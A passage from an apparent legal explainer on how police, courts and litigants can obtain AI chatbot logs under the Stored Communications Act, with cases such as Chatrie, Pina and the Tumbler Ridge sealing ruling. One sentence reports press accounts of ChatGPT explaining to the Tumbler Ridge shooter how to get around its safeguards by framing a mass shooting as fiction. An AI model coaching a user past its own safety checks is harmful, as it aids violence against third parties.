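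A user who gets notice in time can ask a court to block or narrow the demand. If a secrecy order prevents notice, only OpenAI can object, and Pfefferkorn asks whether it would.

These demands are more intrusive when they cover an agent's log. According to Abdalla, Matt O'Shaughnessy, a technologist at the Center for Democracy & Technology, warns that AI tools connected to email, workplace chat or a browser may have access to private messages, browsing history, screenshots and login credentials. Police can get only what the company has kept and can link to a user. But if the driver's agent reads her inbox to find the department's replies, a warrant to OpenAI might produce emails that police would otherwise have to seek from Google.

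### Freezing a log for 90 days

Under the Stored Communications Act (18 U.S.C. § 2703(f)), officials can use a preservation request to have a log preserved for 90 days, and then for another 90. They don't need a judge's approval or any particular level of suspicion.

A preservation request requires the provider to keep a copy of the account as it stood, and officials then need a subpoena or warrant to obtain it. OpenAI says it may notify the user of a preservation request "when circumstances warrant", a weaker promise than the one it makes about disclosure.

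Orin Kerr, a law professor, has argued that preserving someone's messages for the government is a seizure under the Fourth Amendment, because the user can no longer delete them. He thinks officials should ordinarily need probable cause to do this. The usual counterargument is that evidence can disappear in minutes, before officials can get a warrant. That justifies preserving messages for a short time better than it justifies preserving them for six months.

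If the police department had sent a preservation request on October 10, before the driver's deleted chat was purged, OpenAI would have had to keep any remaining records until January 8, 2027, or until April 8 if the department renewed the request. The transcript would still have existed on November 24, when the department rejected her complaint. But only the department could have sought it with a warrant, and she might never have known it still existed.

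She couldn't have sent a preservation request herself, because only governmental entities can use section 2703(f), and OpenAI's policy excludes requests from users and from people involved in lawsuits. OpenAI has a separate process for civil cases (OpenAI, 2026), but it is designed for formal demands served in a lawsuit, and she hasn't sued anyone.

Her closest equivalent to a preservation request is Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 27, which lets someone who expects a lawsuit but can't yet bring it ask a court to preserve evidence. She would have to notify the city at least 21 days before the hearing, which would use up most of the 30 days before OpenAI's deadline. The rule also exists mainly to record testimony from witnesses who might die or disappear, so a judge might not apply it to a chat she deleted herself.

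A sympathetic agency might be more useful. The Stored Communications Act defines "governmental entity" broadly enough to include a state attorney general's office or a city's police oversight body. If one of these opened an investigation in time, it could plausibly send the preservation request itself. But the agency would decide whether to send it, and many towns have no police oversight body.

### How often governments ask

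Government requests to OpenAI have risen quickly from a very low base. The figures below come from the company's reports for four six-month periods.

| Period | Non-content requests (data disclosed) | Content requests (data disclosed) | Emergency requests (data disclosed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–June 2024 | 29 (18) | 8 (6) | 0 |
| July–December 2024 | 57 (43) | 13 (10) | 1 (1) |
| July–December 2025 | 224 (146) | 75 (62) | 10 (1) |
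| January–June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 |

The 2026 figures come from OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* summary page, which gives only the number of requests. Over two years, non-content requests grew about 21-fold and content requests about 18-fold.

These numbers are still tiny compared with ChatGPT's user base. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed data from 392 accounts in response to the requests in the table. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users that October, or roughly two million for every account disclosed. The total leaves out secret national-security demands, which the US government allows companies to report only in broad ranges. OpenAI's range for the same six months was 0 to 249.

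Government requests are growing faster than ChatGPT's audience. Weekly users rose from about 300 million in late 2024 to 800 million in October 2025, while requests rose from 71 in the second half of 2024 to 309 in the second half of 2025. This fits Pfefferkorn's prediction that more investigators would ask for such data once they learned a company could supply it. A former federal prosecutor quoted in Winston & Strawn's *Damien Diggs Discusses Use of Generative AI Chats as Digital Evidence* (2025) also expected many more warrants like the one in Maine.

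Anthropic gets far fewer requests. It reported none for the first half of 2025. For the second half, the latest period listed on its website in July 2026, it reported 2 content requests covering 8 accounts, 20 non-content requests covering 55 accounts, and no emergency requests. It provided data in response to both content requests and 7 of the non-content requests.

Anthropic also counts preservation requests, which OpenAI's tables omit. It received 7 in the second half of 2025, covering 29 accounts, more than three times the number covered by content requests, although some content requests may have come later. If OpenAI's pattern is similar, the number of users whose chats it has preserved could be well above the number whose chats it has handed over.

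Neither company breaks down these totals by type of crime or agency, so readers can't tell how many requests concerned serious crimes such as kidnapping and how many, if any, sought people who had embarrassed an official.

### Searching by place, keyword or prompt

Most warrants start with a suspect, but investigators use a reverse warrant to ask a company who was at a particular place, searched for a particular term or entered a particular prompt. The Maine warrant worked this way, but the agents had specific grounds for suspecting the one person it was likely to identify.

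A broader reverse warrant can expose many innocent people. Pfefferkorn gives the example of a demand to identify everyone who searched Google for a particular street address. The results might include an arsonist, but also party guests, a taxi driver and someone delivering pizza. The equivalent for ChatGPT could be a demand to identify everyone who asked about a certain police officer in the week before someone slashed the officer's tyres. Most of them might have asked because the officer had stopped them.

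OpenAI's rule that a request must unambiguously identify the accounts seems to exclude this kind of search. But the company found an account from its prompts and replies in the Maine case, so it can probably produce a list of several accounts. Investigators quickly took up an earlier kind of reverse warrant, the geofence warrant, which demands that Google identify the phones near a crime scene. Google received its first in 2016, 982 in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020.

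Those numbers appear in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), the court's first decision on geofence warrants. In May 2019 a man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, of $195,000. The police had no suspect, but video showed the robber apparently talking on a phone, so they got a warrant requiring Google to search its Location History records, which logged a phone's position about every two minutes, often to within 20 metres.

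Google first gave the police anonymous records for 19 users within 150 metres of the credit union during the hour around the robbery. The police picked nine, and Google supplied two hours of their movements, including movements outside the 150-metre radius. The police then picked three, and Google gave their names. One was Okello Chatrie, whom prosecutors charged with the robbery.

On June 29, 2026, the court held 6–3 that police conducted a Fourth Amendment search when they obtained Chatrie's location data. Justice Elena Kagan wrote for five justices. A sixth, Neil Gorsuch, agreed with the result but would have asked whether the records were Chatrie's own "papers" or "effects" under the amendment, rather than whether he had a reasonable expectation of privacy.

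The government argued that two hours of data was too little to count as a search. Kagan answered that even a short record can show a visit to a psychiatrist or a political rally, and that the Fourth Amendment sets no minimum amount of data. The police could also choose those two hours from a database covering everyone's movements, so the limit did little to reduce their power.

The government also relied on the third-party doctrine, pointing out that users had to turn Location History on. Kagan replied that nearly everything people do on a smartphone requires some kind of opt-in, including sending an email or saving a photo. In her view, people don't give up their privacy by doing "the ordinary things cell-phone users do".

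That reasoning should protect prompts too, at least on a phone. A chat with an AI assistant resembles the emails and documents that Kagan used as examples of private material stored on a company's servers. Prompts can also reveal why someone went somewhere, which a location record can't. In the New York Times case, Judge Stein took the view that ChatGPT users had weakened their privacy by voluntarily giving their words to OpenAI. That view now looks harder to defend if police rely on it.

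Courts may not agree. The decision concerned location data, and Pfefferkorn notes that many lower courts read the Supreme Court's previous phone-location ruling narrowly. The government could argue that ChatGPT users want the company's system to read what they type, whereas Location History runs in the background. It could also argue, as Winston & Strawn's summary suggests, that people can't expect privacy in chats that companies use to train AI. Gorsuch asked whether the majority meant to abolish the third-party doctrine for anything people share through smartphone apps.

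Even if prompts get full protection, police may be able to search by prompt with a warrant. The court left the appeals court to decide whether the Chatrie warrant was valid at each step. The trial judge had let prosecutors use the evidence regardless, because police had relied on the warrant in good faith, and the court didn't rule on that issue.

Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, would have gone further and held that at least the second and third steps were unconstitutional. The warrant let officers choose whom to investigate more closely without returning to the judge. They first wanted further data on all 19 users, and Jackson wrote that they narrowed the list only because Google insisted. A reverse prompt warrant with the same three steps would have the same weakness, and users would again depend on the company to object.

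In July 2025 Google began storing Location History on users' own devices, and it says it can no longer answer geofence warrants for that data. An AI company could store finished chats the same way, although its servers would still have to process each prompt. The driver would benefit in a second way, because the fullest copy of her log would be on her phone.

### When companies go to the police

Companies also give users' data to the authorities without a demand. By far the largest category is reports of child sexual abuse. US law requires providers that find apparent abuse material to report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, a nonprofit that passes reports to the police. OpenAI made 126,597 reports in the first half of 2026, about 160 times the number of government requests it received. Anthropic made 15,079 (Anthropic, 2026).

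These reports can contain both the material and information about the user who uploaded it. OpenAI says it may submit several reports about one user or one image, so the number of reports isn't a count of offenders. The company must preserve the contents of a report for a year, while police can get 180 days from a preservation request and its renewal.

Emergencies give companies more discretion. The Stored Communications Act permits a provider to disclose a user's messages to the government if it believes in good faith that a danger of death or serious injury requires disclosure without delay. The provider can refuse a police request to do so. OpenAI disclosed data in response to one of the ten emergency requests it received in the second half of 2025. It may have judged that the others weren't real emergencies, or it may have had nothing useful to disclose.

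The figures cover formal requests from the police, so they may not include threats that OpenAI's own staff saw and reported.

Accounts differ on whether Anthropic made such reports easier when it changed its privacy policy on July 8, 2026. The old policy already permitted some disclosures without a court order, but Tech Jack Solutions, a technology website, presented the new policy as permitting disclosure to the police on a "good faith belief", without a court order. ConductAtlas recorded both versions, and the main differences are these.

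| Reason for disclosure | Policy from January 12, 2026 | Policy from July 8, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A government request | Required by law, including to answer requests or assist investigations | Needed to comply with the law, legal process or an enforceable request |
| Danger to people | Anthropic determines that disclosure is necessary for someone's health and safety | Needed to prevent serious harm, or to protect someone's safety |
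| Danger to property | Not listed separately | Needed to prevent serious harm or to protect property |
| Crime | Protection against fraud or credit risk | Needed to address fraud "or other illegal activity" |
| General permission | Whenever the law permits or requires it | Not included |

The new version requires Anthropic to believe in good faith that disclosure is "reasonably necessary" for one of the listed purposes. In cases of danger to people, this is slightly looser than the old wording, which required the company to determine that disclosure was necessary. The bigger change is that Anthropic now names law enforcement as a recipient and its listed purposes cover illegal activity in general, which could include a minor offence that endangers nobody.

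In other respects the new text is tighter. It refers to enforceable government requests and drops the old permission to disclose data to third parties whenever the law allowed. That permission could have covered most of what the new policy spells out. The July change therefore made the policy more explicit about reports to the police, but it is hard to say that it lowered the threshold overall. A privacy policy also can't authorise what a statute forbids, so the limits in the Stored Communications Act would still apply if the Act covers Claude.

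An arrest in Florida less than three months later drew attention to how this works in practice. According to Tech Times UK's *Think Your AI Conversations Are Private?* (2026), a 30-year-old woman allegedly told Claude on September 26 that she intended to "shoot up" the local sheriff's office. A message the next morning mentioned a new gun and a "last chance". According to the arrest report, Anthropic's automated systems flagged the messages, and its staff reviewed them and contacted law enforcement. Deputies detained her at her home, and she was charged with making a written threat.

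According to the sheriff, she said she used AI like a diary. Anthropic hasn't confirmed how it handled her chats, so the account of its role comes from the police. If that account is right, the case fits the emergency exception well. She had apparently named a target and said she had a weapon, and a shooting might have happened before the company received a subpoena.

Companies also face pressure for reporting too little. After a gunman killed two people at Florida State University in April 2025, the Florida Attorney General demanded OpenAI's internal policies on users who threaten others and on when the company reports possible crimes to the police.

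When someone has a grievance against the police, their anger can look like a threat in a chat log. In the Florida case, the agency that made the arrest was also the alleged target. Suppose the driver, still shaken by her stop, types that she'd like to run the officer over. An automated system might flag the message, a reviewer might take it seriously, and the department could read her chat before deciding on her complaint. A reviewer who reads the whole conversation is less likely to mistake anger for a threat than one who sees only the flagged sentence.

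### Subpoenas aimed at critics

The Department of Homeland Security, whose agents got the Maine warrant, has also tried to identify people who criticised its immigration enforcement. In 2025 it sent Meta administrative subpoenas, which an agency can issue without going to a judge, to find out who ran Facebook and Instagram accounts that posted about immigration agents in Montgomery County, Pennsylvania. The account holder challenged the subpoenas in court with help from the American Civil Liberties Union, and the department withdrew them in January 2026.

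In another case, a retired man in Pennsylvania emailed a government lawyer to ask for mercy for an Afghan asylum seeker. Google soon told him that the lawyer's department had demanded information about his account.

The department has said that people who publicise its agents' identities or locations endanger them. That can be true, and threatening an agent is a crime, but filming or criticising officers in public is generally lawful. In the Montgomery County case, the department relied on a customs law meant for records about imported goods. Customs officials had used the same law in 2017 to try to find out who ran an anonymous Twitter account critical of the government, and withdrew the demand a day after Twitter sued. Because the government backed down in these disputes, the courts didn't decide whether it could use the law this way.

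These demands concerned social media and email accounts, but OpenAI's policy would allow a similar one for ChatGPT. A valid subpoena is enough to get a user's name, email address and payment information, so an agency could use one to unmask a critic. The agency would have to specify a particular account. If the driver had used a false name to post a public link to her conversation about the stop, that link might be enough.

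Pfefferkorn asks whether OpenAI would go to court to protect users whose prompts concerned protests, abortion or immigration status, and whether its chief executive's ties to the Trump administration might influence the decision. OpenAI's figures don't settle either question, because although 78 of the 224 non-content requests in the second half of 2025 led to no disclosure, the company doesn't say how many it refused on principle and how many matched no account.

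A company can refuse an administrative subpoena without immediate penalty, because the agency has to ask a court to enforce it. A user can challenge one too, but only if she knows about it. The people in Pennsylvania could challenge theirs because the companies had told them. Agencies often ask companies not to disclose these subpoenas, but such a request generally isn't binding without a court order or a specific law requiring secrecy. Under its own policy, OpenAI should therefore warn the driver before it gives the department her name.

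## The Tumbler Ridge ruling and who else can obtain ChatGPT logs

Suppose prosecutors charge the driver with ignoring the officer's order. Her lawyer hears that after the stop, the officer used a personal ChatGPT account to ask how to write it up. Those chats might show whether the officer remembered giving a clear order twice or settled on that wording later. Police could serve OpenAI with a warrant for the driver's chats, but her lawyer can only send a subpoena for the officer's, and the Stored Communications Act may forbid OpenAI to comply.

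The Act may not cover ChatGPT, though. On December 3, 2026, a federal judge in California found that OpenAI had not shown that it does. If other courts go further and rule that it doesn't, the driver's lawyer could get the officer's chats more easily, but the police might also get the driver's chats more easily.

### What the Act forbids

The Act applies to two kinds of service. An electronic communication service lets its users send or receive electronic messages. A remote computing service offers the public computer storage or processing. One company can provide both. In 2010, a court treated Facebook as an electronic communication service for messages the recipient hadn't opened and as a remote computing service for those the recipient had opened, according to Denver lawyer Donovan Estrada's *From Prompt to Production* (Colorado Lawyer, 2026).

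Section 2702 bans both kinds of provider from knowingly disclosing the contents of users' communications to anyone, but the ban has conditions. An electronic communication service must protect only communications in "electronic storage", meaning temporary copies made on the way to delivery or copies kept for backup. A remote computing service must protect only what it holds solely to store or process data for the customer, and only if it isn't authorised to read the contents to provide some other service. These conditions are important for companies that use customers' data to sell advertising or train AI.

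The statute then lists nine exceptions. One covers government demands under section 2703, whose text protects users less than the warrant rule that companies now apply. It requires a warrant for messages that an electronic communication service has stored for up to 180 days. For older messages, and for anything in a remote computing service, it lets officials use a subpoena or court order if they notify the user. In 2010 a federal appeals court held in *United States v. Warshak* that the Fourth Amendment requires a warrant for the contents of emails, whatever their age. Since then, large providers have generally insisted on a warrant for all content.

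Another exception lets a provider disclose a message if its sender or recipient consents. The user is normally the only human party to a ChatGPT conversation, so her consent should be enough for both the prompts and the replies. The provider may still refuse, but a California appeals court held in 2014 that a subpoena can compel disclosure once the user has consented. If the driver had a court case, she could therefore try to subpoena records that her own export left out, such as the agent's tool calls.

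None of the nine exceptions mentions a subpoena from a criminal defendant or a party to a civil suit, and courts have treated such subpoenas as forbidden. This has sometimes protected people who accuse the powerful. In 2008, a federal court in Virginia blocked State Farm's subpoena to AOL for the emails of two claims adjusters who had accused the insurer of fraud after Hurricane Katrina.

The Act gives account details much less protection from private parties. It limits when a provider can disclose a name or email address to the government but lets the provider disclose them to anyone else. If the driver criticised the officer online under a false name and the officer sued her for defamation, the officer could use a civil subpoena to find out who she was. Courts usually want some evidence that the claim is sound before they unmask an anonymous speaker.

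### The suits over the Tumbler Ridge shooting

On February 10, 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed her mother and younger brother at their home in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the secondary school, and herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025 without telling the police, and she had opened another. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police.

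The British Columbia government, survivors and witnesses are suing OpenAI for negligence in federal court in California, according to CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). Students, teachers and a principal were among those who filed thirty of the complaints in September. These complaints allege that executives put the company's image ahead of public safety, according to MLex's *OpenAI puts image over safety, new lawsuits contend in Canadian mass shooting* (2026). OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, denied that politics or public relations had played any part, according to OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026). Weichel's *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (2026) reports that the company has also filed dozens of motions to dismiss the suits.

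The claimants' court papers quoted Van Rootselaar's chats, and OpenAI and Altman asked Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley to keep the chats sealed. Refusenik's *Federal Judge Forces OpenAI to Reveal Massacre Chatbot Records* (2026) describes the disputed documents as complaints and legal briefs. The claimants already had the passages they quoted, so the dispute was about whether everyone else could read them.

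Federal courts in California presume that court records are public. To seal papers that bear on the merits of a case, a party has to give specific, compelling reasons that outweigh the public's interest in seeing them. The federal appeals court for the region set out that test in 2006, in a Honolulu police detective's suit against the city.

OpenAI based its case for sealing on the Canadian police investigation, British Columbia's privacy law and the Stored Communications Act. The investigation was a weak ground because the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) hadn't asked for sealing and, according to *Your ChatGPT Conversations Are Not Private* (Lee, 2026), took no position on it. Corley called OpenAI's reference to the privacy law "vague". The sealing motions had been pending for more than a month, and no person or body in British Columbia had asserted a privacy interest. The provincial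 government, one of the claimants, opposed sealing. Corley also found that OpenAI had not shown that the Stored Communications Act "applies to ChatGPT".

She also considered a blanket seal particularly inappropriate because the press had already reported many of the messages. The US magazine *Mother Jones* had published two articles about them that autumn. One described ChatGPT explaining how to get around its safeguards by presenting a mass shooting as fiction.

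Corley ordered the papers released on December 8 with narrow redactions, which the claimants had requested. She withheld conversations about making explosives and other weapons, and gave the parties 14 days to meet about a narrow proposal for sealing them. She refused to remove possible sexual content involving a minor, writing that ChatGPT's responses to a user who said she was a minor with mental-health problems were a central issue in the cases.

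Corley found that OpenAI had failed to meet its burden of justifying secrecy, but she did not rule that the Act doesn't cover ChatGPT. She also did not decide whether anyone could force OpenAI to hand over a chat, and her order doesn't bind other trial judges. Lee, a Canadian defence lawyer, takes the case to show that a company can disclose chats at its sole discretion. That would be roughly true under federal statute if the Act didn't apply, but Corley left that question open.

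The case also differs from the driver's because the claimants are using a dead user's chats against the company that stored them, not to prove what a public official had done. British Columbia's privacy commissioner may soon see more of the chats. Lee notes reports that the commissioner is seeking both the logs and OpenAI's records of its decision not to call the police.

The sealing test could help someone with a grievance against the police. If the driver sued the city and quoted her log in the complaint, the city would need a specific and compelling reason, more than embarrassment to the department, to keep the passage from the public.

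### Whether the Act covers a chatbot

Pfefferkorn argues that it does. She notes that for more than 20 years courts have treated the data exchanged between a browser and a website's server as electronic communications, even though there is no person at the other end. They have also counted search queries and text typed into web forms as contents. A prompt is similar, and in her view the model's reply is content too. She cites a paper in which Rick Salgado and Stephanie Pell use the law's legislative history to argue that a prompt qualifies "even if there is no second party or communicant".

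Estrada reaches a similar conclusion more cautiously. He reasons that ChatGPT resembles an electronic communication service because it transmits prompts and replies, and a remote computing service because it keeps them in a history. He also relies on *Frank v. Gaos*, a class action over Google's sharing of search queries. The case is weak support because the parties settled and the Supreme Court sent it back in 2019 without deciding whether the Act protected the queries.

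A prompt is therefore probably an electronic communication, but it's still unclear whether OpenAI *provides* one of the services that the Act covers. In 2005 a federal court in New York considered a case about JetBlue, an airline that had given passengers' data to a military contractor. The court held that when customers sent information to JetBlue's website, the airline was only using an electronic communication service, as any business with a website does. A court could say the same of OpenAI, because a ChatGPT user is writing to the company's product, not sending a message through it to another person.

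The case for calling ChatGPT a remote computing service looks stronger, since it processes and stores what users submit. But the ban on disclosure by those services excludes content that the provider may read to provide other services. OpenAI can train its models on personal chats unless the user opts out, and it is unclear whether that takes those chats outside the ban. By default, OpenAI doesn't train on chats from Enterprise accounts. The Act could therefore protect a city employee's work chats more than the same employee's personal ones.

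The federal government has acted as though the Act applies. In the affidavit for the 2025 ChatGPT warrant, the agent cited the Act's sections on both kinds of service. Pfefferkorn reads this as a concession, though she allows that the agent may have reused a template written for email. When Estrada wrote in mid-2026, no reported decision had directly decided whether the Act protects a one-to-one chat with a chatbot.

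### What changes if the Act doesn't apply

| Situation | If the Act covers ChatGPT | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| The driver subpoenas OpenAI for her own log | Her consent lifts the ban | There is no ban to lift |
| As a defendant, she subpoenas the officer's chats | OpenAI can refuse | A judge can enforce the subpoena if the chats are relevant enough |
| The city wants her chats for a civil suit | It has to get them from her | It can also try OpenAI |
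| The police want her chats | The Act and the Fourth Amendment both restrict them | The Fourth Amendment, state law and OpenAI's policy are what remain |
| OpenAI wants to volunteer her chats to the police | It needs an exception, such as an emergency | The Act doesn't stop it |

Most users would probably be worse off without the Act, because few will ever need to subpoena someone else's chats, while anyone who uses ChatGPT has chats that other people might want.

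The Fourth Amendment would make up for part of the loss. Perkins Coie's *Old Doctrines, New Terrain* reports that speakers at a panel held before the Supreme Court decided *Chatrie* argued that users have a reasonable expectation of privacy in their chatbot conversations. The Court's reasoning has since strengthened that argument. But the amendment wouldn't stop the city's lawyers from sending OpenAI an ordinary civil subpoena if a court held that the city was acting like any other litigant. It also generally wouldn't stop OpenAI from choosing to tell the police what it had read.

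OpenAI's own policy of demanding a warrant would still apply, but the company can change it. State law may be more dependable. Since 2016, a California statute has required California police, but not federal agents, to get a warrant for electronic communications held by a service provider. Its broad definition of a provider could plausibly include OpenAI.

Even when the Stored Communications Act covers a user's chats, a court won't exclude them as evidence just because police violated the Act to get them. The user can sue for damages, but to have the chats excluded, a defendant has to show that the search also violated the Fourth Amendment or a state law with its own exclusion rule. The Act protects users mainly by giving companies a legal reason to refuse to hand over chats.

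### Two murder cases in California

Defendants have tested the ban mostly against social media companies. In *Hunter*, two men facing murder charges in San Francisco subpoenaed Facebook, Instagram and Twitter for posts by the victim and a prosecution witness. The California Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that the consent exception covers posts a user had set to public, according to Justia's summary of *Facebook, Inc. v. Superior Court*. Posts restricted to friends remained protected, even if the user had many friends. The following year the trial judge ordered the companies to hand over private posts anyway, and fined Facebook and Twitter $1,000 each for contempt when they refused.

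A government can use the same exception. The District of Columbia subpoenaed Meta's records while investigating whether the company had misled consumers about how it policed Covid vaccine misinformation. In *Meta Platforms v. DC* (Deahl, 2023), Meta argued that the Act required a warrant, but the appeals court enforced the subpoena because the posts had been public. If the officer had posted a public link to the ChatGPT conversation, the driver's lawyer could use the court's reasoning to get it from OpenAI. That reasoning wouldn't help with a chat the officer kept private.

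The second murder case, *Pina*, could matter far more for AI. Prosecutors charged Adrian Pina with killing his brother Samuel. Adrian's lawyers subpoenaed Snap and Meta for two years of Samuel's posts and messages, hoping for evidence that Samuel had been violent. According to Justia's *Snap, Inc. v. Superior Court*, Snap refused and Meta ignored the subpoena, but the trial judge found good cause and ordered both to comply.

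In July 2024 the California Court of Appeal upheld that result on a ground no court had adopted before. It held that Snap and Meta fall outside the Act because they access their customers' data for their own business purposes, so the Act doesn't prevent them from obeying a subpoena. The California Supreme Court had noted this argument in a 2020 case but left it undecided.

The same reasoning would apply at least as well to a company that trains AI on its users' conversations, and it has no obvious limit. If Snap and Meta are outside the Act, the Act doesn't stop them from giving private messages to an employer, an ex-husband or a police officer who simply asks. *Privacy Protections of the Stored Communications Act Gutted by California Court* (Pell and Salgado, 2024) made similar criticisms of the ruling within a month.

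The companies took the case to the California Supreme Court with support from many organizations. EFF, the Center for Democracy & Technology and Mozilla argued in a joint brief that people can reasonably expect privacy in their messages even though the provider can read them. Yamada's *TLPC Files Amicus Brief in a California Case With Global Privacy Implications* describes another brief, from the Wikimedia Foundation and groups from Pakistan, India and elsewhere. Pina's lawyers replied that the companies were trying to shield evidence merely because it was digital, according to MLex's *Snap, Meta can't shield information because it's digital* (2025).

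The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which backed the companies, lists the case as pending on its page *Snap, Inc. v. Superior Court of San Diego County* (2025). While California's highest court is reviewing an appeals court's ruling, other California courts may find that ruling persuasive but don't have to follow it. Even a final decision from that court wouldn't bind federal judges such as Corley, because the Act is a federal law.

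### The Gambia and Myanmar's generals

The closest precedent for using a company's records against officials is the case The Gambia brought against Myanmar at the International Court of Justice in 2019, accusing it of genocide against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority. In August 2018, Facebook had removed accounts and pages connected to Myanmar's military, including the account of its commander, Min Aung Hlaing, and had kept copies. The Gambia wanted those copies because they might show the generals' intent, which is usually the hardest part of a genocide case to prove.

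A US statute lets parties to foreign and international proceedings ask American courts for evidence, and The Gambia applied under it in 2020. The Stored Communications Act's exception for government process didn't help, because it covers only US federal and state bodies and some foreign governments that have special agreements with Washington. This left The Gambia in much the same position as a private litigant, and Myanmar's officers were very unlikely to consent to disclosure.

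In September 2021 Magistrate Judge Zia Faruqui ordered Facebook to hand over the material. Facebook had deleted the accounts from its platform, so in his view the copies it kept were no longer backups and the Act didn't protect them. He found it "rich with irony" that Facebook presented itself as a defender of privacy.

District Judge James Boasberg reversed that part of the order in December 2021. He held that the Act still protected users' private communications after Facebook had closed their accounts. The Gambia could seek material from Facebook's internal investigation of the accounts only so far as it didn't reveal those communications.

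Boasberg's reading seems right as a general rule. Otherwise a provider could strip a user of protection by banning her, and a driver whose angry chat set off a safety filter would lose her privacy along with her account. But the result was poor for accountability. The Act protected the privacy of officials accused of directing mass killings, and it left Facebook, which had already decided that their accounts were dangerous, to choose what to share. Facebook did voluntarily give some data to United Nations investigators in 2020.

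OpenAI had also banned Van Rootselaar's first ChatGPT account, in June 2025. If OpenAI had proved that the Act covers ChatGPT, Boasberg's decision would have supported an argument that the Act still applied to the account after the ban.

### Wexler's argument and the companies' reply

The law professor Rebecca Wexler has argued, most fully in *Privacy as Privilege* (2021), that courts have misread the Stored Communications Act by turning a general rule of confidentiality into a privilege, which is a right to withhold relevant evidence from a court. The Supreme Court has said that judges shouldn't find a privilege in a statute unless its text clearly requires one. In 1961, for example, it let the government demand the copies a paper company had kept of its reports to the Census Bureau, although a law made the Bureau keep such reports confidential. Since the Stored Communications Act doesn't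 mention defendants' subpoenas, Wexler would let judges enforce them unless they were irrelevant or oppressive.

She also objects that the present reading favours prosecutors, who can use a warrant to get messages that suggest guilt, while defendants can't use a subpoena to get messages that suggest innocence. Prosecutors must disclose favourable evidence that they or the police already have, but they have no general duty to look for more at OpenAI, especially not in the account of their main witness.

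Snap and Meta answered arguments of this kind from defence lawyers and law professors in the *Pina* case. According to MLex's *Snap, Meta say defense lawyers, professors misinterpret Stored Communications Act* (2025), they told the California Supreme Court that the Act unambiguously forbids disclosure unless an exception applies, and that every court to address the question had held that this covers both civil and criminal subpoenas.

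The companies have the stronger argument on the wording of the Stored Communications Act. Congress wrote nine exceptions, including one for a missing children's charity, and it would be strange if there were an unwritten tenth. The census case is also only loosely comparable. The census law restricted the Bureau, and the Court allowed a demand for copies held by someone else, whereas the Stored Communications Act restricts the company that receives the subpoena.

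Wexler's argument about fairness is stronger. Providers usually reply that a defendant can get the messages from the person who sent or received them. In *Pina* the account holder was dead. A police officer has good reason to resist and might invoke the constitutional right against self-incrimination. With email, a second person may have a copy, but the only other party to a private ChatGPT conversation is OpenAI's software. If the officer has deleted the chat or won't produce it, the defendant's lawyer can seek it only from OpenAI.

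The case for privacy is also stronger when there is no second person in the conversation, because people write things to a chatbot that they wouldn't send to anyone. Samuel's family might reasonably object to showing his private thoughts to the man accused of killing him. A judge could read the chats first and pass on only what mattered, as judges already do with some police personnel files and medical records.

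Wexler's reading would do less damage than the appeal ruling in *Pina*. It would open stored messages to subpoenas that a judge can control, but keep the restrictions on the police and on voluntary disclosure. The driver could then seek the officer's chats without giving up the Act's protection against police demands for her own. But the argument about privileges isn't clearly limited to criminal defendants. If they can subpoena a provider because the statute is silent, a company like State Farm that is looking for its critics' emails might be able to do the same. An amendment that created a judge-approved exception for criminal defendants alone would be cleaner than either reading, but only Congress can pass one.

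### What OpenAI asks of a civil claimant

If the driver sues instead, her request falls under the rules for civil requests that OpenAI published on April 24, 2026. The company accepts subpoenas and court orders only from the Superior Court in Santa Clara County and the federal court for Northern California, unless a California court has converted one from another state, so a driver in Ohio would have to go through a California court first. She would then have to serve the subpoena or order on OpenAI's registered agent, because the company refuses service by email, fax, post or customer support. For the logs of users in the European Economic Area and Switzerland, she would have to serve OpenAI's Irish company under Irish law and the relevant rules for cross-border service.

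The request has to identify the product and the account, describe the records specifically, state the period they cover, and give the court, the case name and the case number. OpenAI suggests identifying the account by email address and warns that it may be unable to find one from a name, an IP address, a street address or a phone number. The driver knows the officer's name and badge number, and probably the department's email address, but the officer used a personal account. She might have to get the right address through questions answered under oath before she could write a valid request.

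OpenAI says it will notify the user where legally possible and appropriate before disclosing anything, so the officer would probably get a chance to object.

If the request concerns the other side in a lawsuit, OpenAI may object to producing any data until the claimant has exhausted her efforts to get it from that side. This is sensible in most cases, and Estrada also advises lawyers to try the other side first. He relies on *Flagg v. City of Detroit*, a 2008 decision in a suit that accused city officials of obstructing a murder investigation. The claimant wanted officials' text messages, which a pager company had stored. The court held that the Act barred the company from answering a civil subpoena. But the city had hired the company and could ask for the messages, so the court could order the city to get them.

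*Flagg* helps against a public body that pays for its own AI accounts. A claimant who thinks a benefits office used ChatGPT Enterprise to reject her claim can demand the chats from the office, and a court can order the office to retrieve them. The city has no such control over an officer's personal account, so the driver would have to sue the officer as well, or subpoena the officer as a witness, and ask the judge to order an export. Estrada cites a Kansas case in which a court made a litigant consent to the release of his stored emails, and the same order might work here.

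She could lose a deleted chat before she had exhausted her other options. Civil lawsuits usually take months to reach the stage where the parties exchange evidence, and OpenAI would normally have purged the chat long before then.

Neither these rules nor OpenAI's policy on government requests describes what a criminal defendant should do. If the driver's lawyer subpoenaed the officer's chats before trial, OpenAI would probably object under the Act, as it did before Corley, and the trial judge would have to decide whether the Act covers ChatGPT.

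## United States v. Heppner and chats about one's own legal case

While her lawyer tries to get the officer's chats, the driver may be adding to her own. Suppose that after prosecutors charge her, she asks ChatGPT which parts of her account look weak, whether to admit that she heard one order, and how to explain the two beers. Unlike her log of what happened at the roadside, this chat records how she reasons about the stop, including doubts she would never voice in court, and the prosecutor would want to read it.

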